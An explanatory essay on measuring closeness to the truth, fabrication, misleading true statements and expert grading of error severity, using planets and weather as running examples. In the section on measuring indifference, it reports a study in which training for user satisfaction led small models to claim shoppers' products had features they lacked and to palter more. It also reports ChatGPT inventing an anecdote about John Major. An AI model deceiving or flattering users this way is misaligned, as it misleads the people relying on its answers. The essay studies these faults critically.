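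This is the likeness approach. In the weather example, the distance between two kinds of weather is the number of features on which they differ. "Cold, rainy, windy" has one error in three, "cold, dry, windy" has two and "cold, dry, still" has three. If a claim leaves something open, Tichý and Oddie average the distances of all the possibilities that it allows. "Hot", for example, allows four kinds of weather, with distances of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so its average distance is 1. (The encyclopedia's table gives 1.3, which seems to be a slip.)

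| Statement, if the truth is hot, rainy and windy | True or false | Average distance from the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hot, rainy, windy | True | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | True | 0.5 |
| Hot | True | 1 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | False | 1 |
| Hot or rainy | True | 1.17 |
| Hot or cold | True | 1.5 |
| Cold, dry, windy | False | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | False | 3 |

This ranking is much better than Popper's because it places some falsehoods closer to the truth than others. It also puts "cold, rainy, windy" ahead of the true but less informative "hot or rainy".

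It's not clear that averaging is right, though. "Hot or dry" and "hot or dry or windy" are both true, and the first is more informative, but its average distance is 1.5, compared with 1.43 for the second. Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a measure that avoids this by averaging two figures, the smallest distance and the sum of the distances. It always ranks a more informative truth above a less informative one. But it also puts "cold, dry, still", at 3, closer to the truth than "cold and dry", at 3.5, even though "still" is a further mistake. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner, who prefer a consequence approach, argue that there's no objective way to choose between such measures.

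On any of these measures, learning something true can take a person further from the truth. Suppose someone believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7. They will conclude that there are 100.

### Minnesotan weather

Miller's best-known objection to the likeness approach is that the number of errors depends on the language. Weather could be called "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Someone who knows whether the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, and vice versa, so the two vocabularies can describe all the same weather.

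| Weather | Errors | The same weather in the new vocabulary | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The order has reversed. "Cold, rainy, windy" was the best of the false statements and is now the worst, although neither the weather nor what each statement says about it has changed. Truth differs in this respect, because a true statement stays true when it is translated.

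Neither vocabulary is logically more basic than the other. "Minnesotan" may seem artificial to us because Miller defined it in terms of "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with the new vocabulary would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and could call it artificial for the same reason.

Defenders of the likeness approach can instead argue that some properties are more natural than others. Rain and wind are real features of the world, while "Minnesotan" groups hot, wet days with cold, dry days that share only the label. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science had to discover which properties are genuine. If so, we might not yet know which errors to count. Learning only that it's raining favours "cold, rainy, windy" over "cold, dry, windy" if rain is one of the features that count, but not necessarily if the features are hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.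 A forecaster would need evidence about which properties are genuine, perhaps about which ones have causes and effects.

Tichý's more radical reply was to deny that descriptions in the two vocabularies mean the same thing. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours in the original vocabulary because they differ in one feature, while their supposed translations differ in three. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what makes it that possibility, then the translations are wrong and the order of closeness to the truth has not reversed. The awkward result is that two teams of forecasters could study the same weather with the same evidence and make corresponding predictions, yet one team would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

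The appeal to natural properties is more convincing, at least for the weather, but it's less useful when both ways of describing something are natural. For example, the answer that puts Earth second from the Sun and Venus third makes two errors if we check each planet's position. If we instead check which two planets come second and third, and then which of them is nearer the Sun, the answer gets only the order wrong and so makes one error. An astronomer might use either description. The basketball report that confused Lou Williams with Solomon Hill had the same problem, since we can count either two wrong numbers or one wrong name.

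### Choosing a scale

Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, argues that no single formula for closeness fits all our judgments even about numbers, which look easier to compare than weather because we can subtract one from another. If Bob received 8 dollars, an estimate of 4 is off by 4 and an estimate of 16 is off by 8, but they could be equally bad because one is half the right amount and the other is double. And 99 seems a better estimate of 100 than 9 is of 8, although both are off by one. The philosopher Theo Kuipers has proposed separate measures for absolute and fractional distance.

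Which of two false answers is closer to the truth can depend on whether we measure error by difference or by ratio. Suppose one person thinks there are four planets and another thinks there are thirteen. The right number is eight, so four is closer by difference, since it's off by four rather than five. But thirteen is closer by ratio, since it's about 1.6 times the right number, while four is half of it.

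Mărginean also has examples in which neither kind of distance seems to work. If a house contains 90 legs and everybody in it has two, 94 seems a better answer than 91, because the number of legs must be even. Romania's national day commemorates an event of 1918, but a guess of 1859 seems closer than a guess of 1929, because two of the Romanian principalities united in 1859 and nothing comparable happened in 1929. These examples are less persuasive, because they seem to show that 94 and 1859 are more sensible guesses, and a more sensible guess can still be further from the truth.

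### Romero's partial truth

In *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, the astrophysicist Gustavo Romero (2026) accepts that someone has to choose the scale, the list of claims and how important each claim is, and he builds a measure in which he states those choices openly. The measure uses the best available evidence to estimate how well particular claims fit the facts, not how far a theory is from the whole truth. It leaves classical logic unchanged.

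For a claim about a quantity, let μ be the value that it asserts, e the value that the evidence supports, and s a scale chosen for the problem. The degree of partial truth is

V = 1 − min(1, |μ − e| / s)

The fraction |μ − e| / s is the normalized discrepancy, which Romero caps at 1. For the number of planets, e is 8. If we also use 8 as the scale, "nine" gets 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. "Sixteen" and "nine billion" both get 0 because they reach the cap. Romero therefore recommends keeping the uncapped discrepancy whenever differences beyond that point matter. If we instead use a scale of 1, because a count of planets is no good unless it's exact, "nine" also gets 0.

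A description with several claims gets the average of their values. Earlier versions of the theory averaged two claims at a time, so the result could depend on which pair was averaged first. Three claims with values of 1, 0.5 and 0, for example, could come out at 0.375 or 0.625. Romero first splits the description into a fixed list of elementary claims and then averages them all at once, which gives 0.5. Multiplying the values would also avoid this problem, but a single claim with a value of 0 would then give the whole description a value of 0.

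A plain average is easy to inflate. In Romero's example, a laboratory report says that a specimen has an electrical resistance of 10 ohms, when the measured value is 100. With 100 ohms as the scale, the claim gets 0.1. Now add nine correct claims about the positions of some marks on the specimen holder. The average rises to 0.91, although the report is no better at predicting the resistance. Romero's solution is to give each claim a relevance r between 0 and 1 for the problem at hand, and to use the weighted mean:

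V = (r₁V₁ + r₂V₂ + … + rₙVₙ) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

If the resistance has a relevance of 1 and the marks have a relevance of 0, the report again gets 0.1, however many marks it describes.

Relevance does change the ranking of the two faulty answers about the planets. Suppose we treat each position as either right or wrong and keep 8 as the scale for the count. With equal weights, "nine; Venus second, Earth third" gets 0.96 and "eight; Earth second, Venus third" gets 0.33, so the answer with the wrong count looks far better. If only the count is relevant, the first answer gets 0.875 and the second gets 1, which is the right order for someone who wanted to know how many planets there are.

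But Romero admits that claims with even a little relevance can still make up for an important error. Suppose we use the strict scale, so "nine" gets 0, and the answer adds twenty correct facts about the planets, each with a relevance of 0.2. The answer then scores 4/5, or 0.8, despite getting the count wrong. This can happen with any automatic score that averages weighted claims. Romero considers using the lowest value among the relevant claims instead, which would prevent this, but prefers the mean because it shows how much of a description is accurate overall. Any condition that a description must meet needs a separate check. This rule is sensible, but it means that the score can't identify a crucial error by itself. The mean doesn't penalise omissions either.

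Romero also acknowledges that the rankings can be fragile. In another example, two electrical components have measured resistances of 100 and 200 ohms. Description A gives them as 90 and 240 ohms, while description B gives them as 98 and 250. If we weight the components equally and divide each discrepancy by the measured value, B scores higher, 0.865 to 0.85. If we instead divide by the width of each component's operating range, which is 200 ohms for both, A scores higher, 0.875 to 0.87. The weights matter too. When we divide by the measured values, B scores higher only if the first component has more than 5/13 of the total weight. And replacing A's "exactly 240 ohms" with two claims, "at least 240" and "at most 240", raises A's score from 0.85 to 0.9 under equal weights, even though its meaning is unchanged.

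### True enough

Elgin asks whether a falsehood is good enough for its purpose. Scientists use many statements they know to be false, such as that gas molecules are perfect spheres. In *True Enough*, she calls these felicitous falsehoods and argues that they are "true enough to serve their epistemic purposes". Real molecules are not spheres, but the difference does not affect the relationship between a gas's pressure and its volume.

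A felicitous falsehood doesn't have to be close to the truth. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) gives the example of biologists who model a species as having an infinite population. Every real population is finite, and no finite number is close to infinity, so the assumption is about as wrong as a claim about population size could be if we measure error by numerical distance. But chance has no noticeable effect on which genes spread in an infinite population, so the model lets biologists study the other causes separately. The same assumption would be useless for working out how many animals to feed.

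Elgin points out that a model can be a good approximation in one way and not in another. Some models are slightly off in every case. Others are accurate in nearly all cases but badly wrong in a few, or accurate about a group but wrong about every individual in it. An economist who assumes that buyers are perfectly rational may predict total car sales well without describing any customer correctly. All of these models could get the same score for closeness to the truth, but they would mislead different people.

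Soazig Le Bihan argues in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* that felicitous falsehoods have only instrumental value. Elgin replies that an inaccurate model can be preferable to the exact truth, because too much detail hides the pattern someone is trying to understand. For judging errors, this disagreement matters less than Elgin's requirement that people know a felicitous falsehood is false and reason with it without believing it. Someone who sincerely tells a child that there are nine planets has therefore not produced a felicitous falsehood, even if the mistake does no harm.

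### How much the facts settle

When the true number is eight, it is very nearly a plain fact that nine is closer to the truth than nine billion. Nine lies between eight and nine billion, so any measure that respects the order of the numbers will put it closer, or at worst tie the two because both are past some limit. Four and thirteen lie on opposite sides of eight, so to compare them we also have to choose whether to measure distance by differences or ratios. To compare "cold, rainy, windy" with "cold, dry, still", we have to decide that heat, rain and wind are the features to count. Miller showed that this is a choice, though it is easy to defend.

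Comparing "nine" with the swap of Venus and Earth takes more than this, because the errors are about different things. One answer gets the count wrong and the other misplaces two planets, but the facts don't determine how many misplaced planets are as bad as a count that is off by one. That depends on what the answer is for. If someone wants the number of planets, it is a fact that "nine" gives them the wrong number and the swapped answer gives them the right one, so the comparison isn't just a matter of opinion.

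## Invented content and true sentences that mislead

Measures of closeness to the truth only compare claims with facts, so they help little with two of the faulty answers about the planets. One gives the correct number but credits it to a report that does not exist. The other says, truthfully, that schoolchildren learned for decades that there were nine.

### Made up but true

Suppose someone asks a model how long a day lasts on Neptune. Neither its training data nor the documents it has searched contain the answer, but it produces "about 16 hours", which happens to be correct.

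This is a fabrication, since no source supports it, but it contains no false claim and the user ends up with a true belief. The fault is that the answer doesn't depend on the facts. If a day on Neptune lasted 30 hours, the model could just as easily have produced "about 16 hours". An answer produced this way is unreliable even when it is correct, like the time on a stopped clock.

The figure for Neptune is correct, but it is worthless as evidence because the model made it up. The problem only becomes visible over many answers. If the model makes up a hundred figures in the same way, most will probably be false, and a user who happens to check the one about Neptune will have a bad reason to trust the rest.

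Fabrication is also hard to prove. Everything a model writes comes from its training data in some sense, so "no basis in any source" has to mean that no source supports the particular claim. For example, the system that correctly dated the London mayoral election in the study by Maynez and colleagues may well have learned the year in training. Its summary would then be unfaithful to the article, but the year would not be a fabrication. Checking this would require searching the training data, which outsiders can rarely do.

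An invented citation is easier to catch. "Eight, according to this report" contains two claims, one about the number of planets and one about a report. If the report doesn't exist, the second claim is false even if the number is right. The citation also makes the number seem better supported than it is. A reader who looks for the report will waste time and may start to doubt a correct number.

Inventing citations is a crucial error when the citations are the whole answer. Wyatt's *Output first* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a philosophical theory of truth and gets five that do not exist. Inventing precedents for a lawyer who needs them would also be a crucial error.

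### Frankfurt on indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) gives an account of what is wrong with content like this even when it is true. Liars need a view of what is true, because they want to steer people away from it. Bullshitters, in Frankfurt's sense, don't care whether what they say is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that bullshit "need not be false". The bullshitter may not want to deceive anyone about the facts, but "what he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". He wants people to think he is trying to inform them.

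Fisher (2024) uses the philosopher Andreas Stokke's summary, which breaks the account into four conditions. Bullshitters are indifferent to whether their statements are true, they are indifferent to what the audience believes, they intend to hide that they are bullshitting, and they are not lying. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He doesn't know or care whether that's true, and he doesn't care whether anyone believes it, as long as the audience thinks he is sincere.

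Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, define bullshit in a logic of belief, intention and communication. Let S be the speaker and H the hearer. Cₛₕ p means that S communicates p to H, Bₛ p means that S believes p, and Iₛ p means that S intends p to be the case. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

- Lying: Cₛₕ p ∧ Bₛ ¬p ∧ Iₛ Bₕ p. The speaker communicates p, believes that p is false, and intends the hearer to believe p.
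- Bullshit: Cₛₕ p ∧ ¬Bₛ p ∧ ¬Bₛ ¬p. The speaker communicates p without believing either that p is true or that it is false.

Their example of bullshit is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who advises clients to buy stocks but has no idea whether they should.

This definition captures ignorance better than indifference. It counts a student who has no idea how many planets there are and guesses "nine" in a quiz as bullshitting, although everyone knows that quiz answers can be guesses. It also excludes a car salesman who thinks his cars are good but would praise them just as warmly if he didn't. Frankfurt's account seems to get both cases right, but it depends on the speaker's attitudes and aims, and it's not obvious that a language model has any.

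### Whether a chatbot can be indifferent

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's account to chatbots in the paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They argue that developers design language models to produce convincing text, not to report facts, so the models are indifferent to truth even when their answers are correct. They call bullshit hard when it is intended to mislead people about the speaker's aims, and soft when it isn't. They conclude that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and may also be hard bullshit if a program that imitates a human conversation partner can have intentions.

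One of their aims is to replace the word "hallucination". Hallucinating means misperceiving something, and a model doesn't perceive anything. The word also suggests that something unusual happens when a model gets an answer wrong, although the same process produces the right answers.

Others prefer "confabulation", a term from psychology and medicine for the way some people with memory damage fill gaps with invented memories they sincerely believe. The term fits the Neptune answer quite well, because it describes gap-filling without implying a wish to deceive. But it suggests that the model has something like memories and beliefs, and that it fills gaps only when it gets things wrong. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject both "confabulation" and "hallucination".

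Fisher objects that a model may not be capable of indifference. If it has no mental states, it lacks an attitude to truth only in the way that a stone does. One could reply that indifference just means having no attitude, but then it's unclear that the model says anything at all, just as nobody is asking for quiet when wind in the trees makes a sound like "shhh".

Fisher's solution is to define "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning minds. A system does it when it produces content in answer to a request for facts "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described one in the summer of 1992, with photographers, laughing onlookers and Major's good-natured smile. In November, it answered the same question by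 saying that there was no record of such an event. The November answer illustrates what Fisher thinks a checking step could do, though it probably wasn't a lasting fix, since other users could still get false stories.

By this definition, a system that looks up its answer is not bullshitting, even if it relies on a poor source and gets the answer wrong. If an assistant searches the web, finds an old textbook and answers "nine", it has made something close to an honest mistake. The definition usefully separates fabrication from error, but a reader can't apply it to the text alone, because "nine" looks the same whether or not the system checked anything.

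Wyatt reports a different objection, from Gunkel and Coghlan, that models trained for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. If so, we need to measure whether a model is indifferent, since we can't infer it from the way language models work.

### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure it by comparing what a model asserts with what it appears to believe. To estimate its belief in a statement, they ask it a multiple-choice question and read off the probability that it assigns to the answer "true". Call this probability p. They also record whether the model asserts the statement (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

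BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((M₁ − M₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

M₁ is the average p for the statements the model asserts, M₀ is the average for those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it asserts. The quantity r is the correlation between beliefs and claims.

For example, suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely ones and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs. If it denies the two likely statements and asserts the two unlikely ones, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. A consistent liar therefore gets the same score as an honest speaker, as Frankfurt's account requires, since both respond to the truth. If the model asserts all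 four statements, it may be completely indifferent to the truth, but r is undefined because there are no denials to compare.

Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to produce answers that people rate highly. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training them for immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, a customer asked whether a product had a certain feature. The information available to the model showed that the product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open.

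| What Llama-3-8b knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. The training changed what the models claimed more than what they seemed to believe, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. This is good evidence against the view that a language model never represents truth, though it depends on treating a probability in a multiple-choice test as a belief. It also suggests that indifference to truth varies with training. The researchers had optimised small models to please customers, so the size of the effect may not generalise to assistants trained partly for accuracy.

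Liang and colleagues also sorted the models' language into four categories adapted from earlier work on human bullshit. Answers to the planets question could include all four.

| Category | Meaning | Possible answer about the planets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent text without substance | The Solar System is a breathtaking family of worlds |
| Paltering | True statements that create a false impression | Schoolchildren learned for decades that there were nine |
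| Weasel words | Vague phrases that avoid commitment | Many experts might put it at around eight or nine |
| Unverified claim | A confident statement without evidence | There are definitely nine |

All four became more common in the shop after training. Paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. The increases were smaller, about 4% to 10%, on two other sets of questions, one about politics and one covering many kinds of assistant. After training, paltering also harmed shoppers' choices the most, overtaking unverified claims.

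In tests of several larger models, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer increased empty rhetoric and paltering, most of all in GPT-4o-mini. Weasel words were the most common category in political answers. Some of them may be reasonable caution, because "it could be argued" accurately describes many political opinions.

The categories are hard to apply. When people sorted the same kind of text, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Another model, o3-mini, did the sorting and matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but matching a majority is weaker evidence when people agree so little. "Unverified claim" is also so broad that it covers a plain "eight" given without evidence, which few people would call bullshit.

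### Judging the output alone

Wyatt, following Gunkel and Coghlan, would look only at what the model produces, not at its attitudes. This allows for the same model inventing five articles one day and writing a useful review of someone's draft the next. If all of its output counts as bullshit because of how it works, the word doesn't help anyone tell the invented articles from the useful review.

The philosopher Florian Cova gives an example in which the speaker does track the truth. A tourist in Nice orders a dish that the waiter describes as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and gets sardines in oil. The name does correspond to the dish, and an experienced diner might guess what it was. Cova counts the name as bullshit because it looks much more informative than it is. Wyatt simplifies this into the rule that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry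 is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

That rule covers the invented articles and the sardines, but it is too broad. If someone wants to know the number of planets, neither the honest mistake "nine" nor the true statement that Venus is second from the Sun furthers their aims. The rule puts both in the same category as an invented source, so it can't replace a definition of fabrication.

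Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the label, arguing that it conflicts with good teaching practice and undermines efforts to reduce the harm that chatbots do in universities. Whatever we call a fabricated claim, the useful question is whether any source supports it, which we can answer without a theory of the model's mind.

### How a true sentence produces a false belief

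Whether a sentence is misleading depends on the reader, not on the source. The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of implicature is the standard explanation of how people get more from a sentence than it literally states. Grice observed that people in conversation normally assume they are cooperating. Under his maxims, as Sakama and colleagues list them, speakers should avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. An implicature is something a hearer infers by assuming the speaker is following these maxims.

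The remark about schoolchildren works like this:

1. The reader asks how many planets there are.
2. The reply describes what children used to learn, which doesn't literally answer the question.
3. The reader assumes that the reply is relevant, so it must bear on the present number.
4. The reader also assumes that the reply is informative enough. If the number had changed, it would have mentioned that.
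5. The only number in the reply is nine, so the reader concludes that there are nine planets.

Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion is false. The conclusion doesn't follow logically from the remark, so van Deemter's classes, read literally, treat the remark as independent of the facts. Adding "but astronomers now count eight" would remove the implicature without contradicting anything. In classical logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more.

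An omission can therefore give the reader a false belief, not just leave a gap in what they know. *Truthfully Misleading* (2021) describes linguistic communication as a way of changing the addressee's view of the world. The remark about schoolchildren makes that view less accurate, even though it contains nothing false.

### Withholding and half-truth

Sakama and colleagues have definitions for this as well. A speaker withholds p if she believes p, doesn't communicate it, and intends the hearer not to believe it:

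¬Cₛₕ p ∧ Bₛ p ∧ Iₛ ¬Bₕ p

A half-truth is a true statement that the speaker uses to lead the listener to a false conclusion. In an example from Sakama and colleagues, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job, but not that the company is almost bankrupt. He expects her to conclude that his income is stable. The full definition requires John to believe what he tells her and to intend her to believe it. He must also think that his income isn't stable, that Mary doesn't yet believe it is, and that the news about the job will convince her. He must intend her to draw this conclusion and not correct her. Sakama and colleagues prove that anyone who tells a half-truth in this sense is also withholding the information that the conclusion is false.

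Van Deemter adapts both definitions to generated text by dropping the speaker's beliefs and intentions and referring to the facts instead. Here → means "if … then", and ⊨ with nothing in front of it means that the statement after it is true.

- Withholding: ¬Cₛₕ q ∧ Bₕ(q → Cₛₕ q) ∧ ⊨ q. The text does not communicate q, the reader believes that it would have done so if q were true, and q is true.
- Half-truth: Cₛₕ p ∧ ¬Cₛₕ r ∧ Bₕ(p → r) ∧ ⊨ p ∧ ⊭ r. The text communicates p but not r, the reader believes that r is true if p is, and p is true but r is false.

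Van Deemter's example of withholding is a weather forecast that doesn't mention an approaching hurricane. People assume that a forecast would mention one, so they wrongly conclude that none is coming.

The remark about schoolchildren fits both definitions. Under the definition of a half-truth, p is that children learned for decades that there were nine planets, and r is that there are nine now. Under the definition of withholding, q is that the number has changed since then. The reader expects the reply to mention any change, so when it mentions none, the reader infers that there are still nine.

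The formulas describe when a reader is misled, but they don't give a way to detect it. Whether a text misleads depends on what the reader believes about p and r, or about when the text would mention q. An astronomer wouldn't accept that if children learned nine, there are nine, so the same remark is not a half-truth for an astronomer. Van Deemter notes that no existing inference program could tell whether a text withholds information or tells a half-truth, and expects human annotators to disagree substantially.

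### Whether misleading is better than lying

Many people think it is less bad to mislead someone with a true statement than to lie. Sakama and colleagues follow this view when they advise dishonest agents to prefer half-truths to withholding information, withholding information to bullshit, and bullshit to lies, as long as the preferred method achieves the aim. To support ranking bullshit above lying, they cite Frankfurt's remark that people tolerate it better. But Frankfurt also called bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", so people's tolerance may add to the harm it does.

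The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that, outside special settings, misleading is no better than lying, all else being equal. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner with peanut oil. When she asks whether there are peanuts in it, he truthfully answers that he didn't put any in. It would be absurd to think even slightly better of George because he avoided a lie. Saul accepts that choosing to mislead rather than lie can reveal something about a person's character, but not that this choice makes the act any better.

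Defenders of the traditional view often say that a person who draws a conclusion shares responsibility for it. Jonathan Webber instead bases his defence on trust. If we catch someone misleading us, we can no longer rely on what they imply, but we can still rely on what they state. If we catch them lying, we can rely on neither. Clea Rees argues that misleading is generally worse, because it exploits more trust. A liar needs us only to accept a statement, while a misleader also needs us to work out in good faith what the statement implies.

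Saul's example is convincing about George, but much of the reason is that he plans to kill Frieda. Suppose a language model without intentions produces the same sentence about the peanuts. Then there is no murderer to blame, and no one to credit for avoiding a lie. The people who trained or deployed the model may have intentions, and they may have been negligent, but they didn't choose the sentence. Liang and colleagues treat models as agents because, they argue, training gives a model an "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritises. Even if they are right, a misleading answer would be no safer for Frieda.

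Webber's point about trust still applies when there is no speaker, because it concerns what the listener can rely on afterwards. A careful user can work with a system by asking direct questions, such as "How many planets are there now?", but only if its individual sentences are always true. On the other hand, someone who checks each sentence will catch a false one but not a true one that misleads. Whether false or misleading sentences are worse therefore depends on how people use the text, and there's no general reason to excuse an answer because every sentence in it is true.

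### What there can be more or less of

Whether a single detail is fabricated is close to a yes-or-no question, because either some source supports it or none does. A whole passage can be more or less fabricated. A citation with a real author and journal but a made-up title is partly fabricated, while nearly everything that happens in the story about John Major and the pond is invented. But the amount of fabrication doesn't determine how bad it is. A page of sound medical advice with one made-up dose contains much less fabrication than the pond story and could do far more harm.

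Sakama and colleagues treat one lie as bigger than another if it states everything the other does and adds a further claim. The same test works for fabrication, so an invented report with an invented author is a bigger fabrication than the invented report alone. But this test can't rank an invented report against an invented length for Neptune's day, since neither contains the other.

Indifference to truth also comes in degrees, at least as the Bullshit Index measures it. But the index measures a model's behaviour over many statements, so it can't show that one answer is more of a fabrication than another.

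How misleading a statement is depends on the share of readers who gain a false belief from it and on how wrong that belief is. The probability that it misleads a randomly chosen reader equals that share, so it isn't a third measure. Suppose 100 people read the remark about schoolchildren and 60 end up believing that there are nine planets. If 40 of those 60 already believed it, the remark misled 20 people and failed to correct the other 40, which is a different fault.

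Measuring the size of a false belief means applying truthlikeness to what readers believe instead of what the text states. It makes more sense to report this size separately from the share of readers misled than to combine the two into an average error per reader, because one reader with a very large error can dominate the average. For the remark, counting only the errors of the 20 people it misled, the average is 0.2 planets. If 100 people read a joke about there being nine billion planets and one of them believes it, the average is about 90 million.

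Adding true information doesn't always reduce either of them. Sakama and colleagues see no reason to keep half-truths small, because a speaker who tells more of the truth conceals less of it. That holds if the extra information is about what the speaker is concealing. But if the reply about schoolchildren also mentioned that textbooks, posters and museums all showed nine planets, it would contain more truth and probably mislead more people. Measuring how many would require asking readers what they believe before and after reading it.

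## How experts grade the severity of errors

Asking readers what they believe before and after reading a text takes a lot of time, so evaluators usually ask an expert to estimate the effect of each error. The expert marks the errors and grades each one, for example as minor or major. A formula may then turn the grades into a score. The practice is oldest in translation, and researchers have since used similar scales for clinical notes and chatbot answers.

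### Minor, major and critical

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for grading translations, came out of an EU-funded project in 2014. It combines a list of error types, such as mistranslation, omission and bad grammar, with a severity scale. W3C's *MQM Terminology* describes severity as "the effect of the error on the usability of the text". *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* notes that Sharon O'Brien had already described minor, major and critical errors in 2012. In MQM, "accuracy" means faithfulness to the source text, not agreement with the facts.

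*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) lists the four default severity grades and their penalty points in MQM 2.0, the current version.

| Grade | Meaning | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | A change that the reviewer would prefer, or an error that isn't the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is for its purpose | 1 |
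| Major | Serious effect on any of these, because the meaning changes significantly or the error is in a prominent place | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

Evaluators can use fewer grades or different penalties, as long as the penalties rise steeply from one grade to the next. They can also weight each type of error. For example, they might weight accuracy errors more heavily than style errors in a contract, and do the opposite in an advertisement.

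To calculate the basic score, an evaluator multiplies the penalty for each error by the weight of its type and adds up the results. If P is this total and W is the number of words, the score is

100 × (1 − P / W)

Suppose a translation of 500 words has four minor errors and two major ones, and every type has a weight of 1. P is 4 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 14, so the score is 97.2. If one of the major errors were critical instead, P would be 4 + 5 + 25 = 34 and the score would be 93.2. An earlier version of MQM recommended penalties of 1, 10 and 100, under which the two translations would score 95.2 and 77.2.

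This score is better understood as a way to compare translations graded under the same rules than as the portion of the text that is correct, which is how Lommel and colleagues describe it. It can't measure that portion when errors have different penalties, because six errors in 500 words don't make 22.8% of a text wrong. Clients set their own pass marks, and in many systems a single critical error fails a translation.

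*Preliminary Stage*, part of a tutorial on MQM, explains that there is no universal way to score translations, because an error can be critical in one project and minor in another. For example, a wrong number of planets could ruin an astronomy exam, but few readers of a novel would care if a character got it wrong in passing.

### Choosing the weights

WMT, an annual conference that compares machine translation systems, has used MQM for its human evaluations since 2021. The weights researchers use there go back to *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a Google study by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021). Professional translators graded ten German translations of each of 1,418 English passages, and ten English translations of each of 2,000 Chinese passages. Most of the translations came from machines and a few from people. Three of the translators graded each translation, marking at most five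 errors per passage.

Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical grade because whether an error is critical usually depends on how people will use the text, and these were general news articles with no particular use. They gave a major error 5 penalty points and a minor error 1, except for minor punctuation errors, which they gave only 0.1. They gave 25 to a passage too garbled to pick out individual errors.

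To choose the penalty for a major error, "Experts, Errors, and Context" kept the minor penalty at 1 and tried major penalties from 1 to 10. For each value, the study resampled the data to see how much the ranking of the translation systems changed. A penalty of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart. This is a sensible way to choose a weight for ranking systems, but it doesn't show that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one, because the study didn't ask readers how many minor errors they would accept to avoid a major one.

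The grades also mean different things in the two versions. For Freitag and colleagues, an error is minor if it doesn't change the meaning and wouldn't mislead anyone, such as an awkward phrase. An error is major if it may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a visible or important place. So a false claim will often be major even if it hardly matters to the reader.

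Suppose the sentence to be translated says that there are eight planets, that Venus is second from the Sun and that Earth is third. Freitag and colleagues told their graders to mark each mistranslated word separately, so swapping Venus and Earth would probably count as two errors.

| Mistake in the translation | Freitag and colleagues | MQM 2.0, if the purpose is to give the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
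| "Nine" instead of "eight" | One major error, 5 points | One critical error, 25 points |
| Venus and Earth swapped | Two major errors, 10 points | Two minor errors, 2 points |

The order reverses because MQM 2.0 refers to the purpose of the text and the simpler version does not. The omission may not matter much for general news, but when a text answers a specific question, a scale that doesn't account for the question can rank a harmless mistake as worse than a wrong answer.

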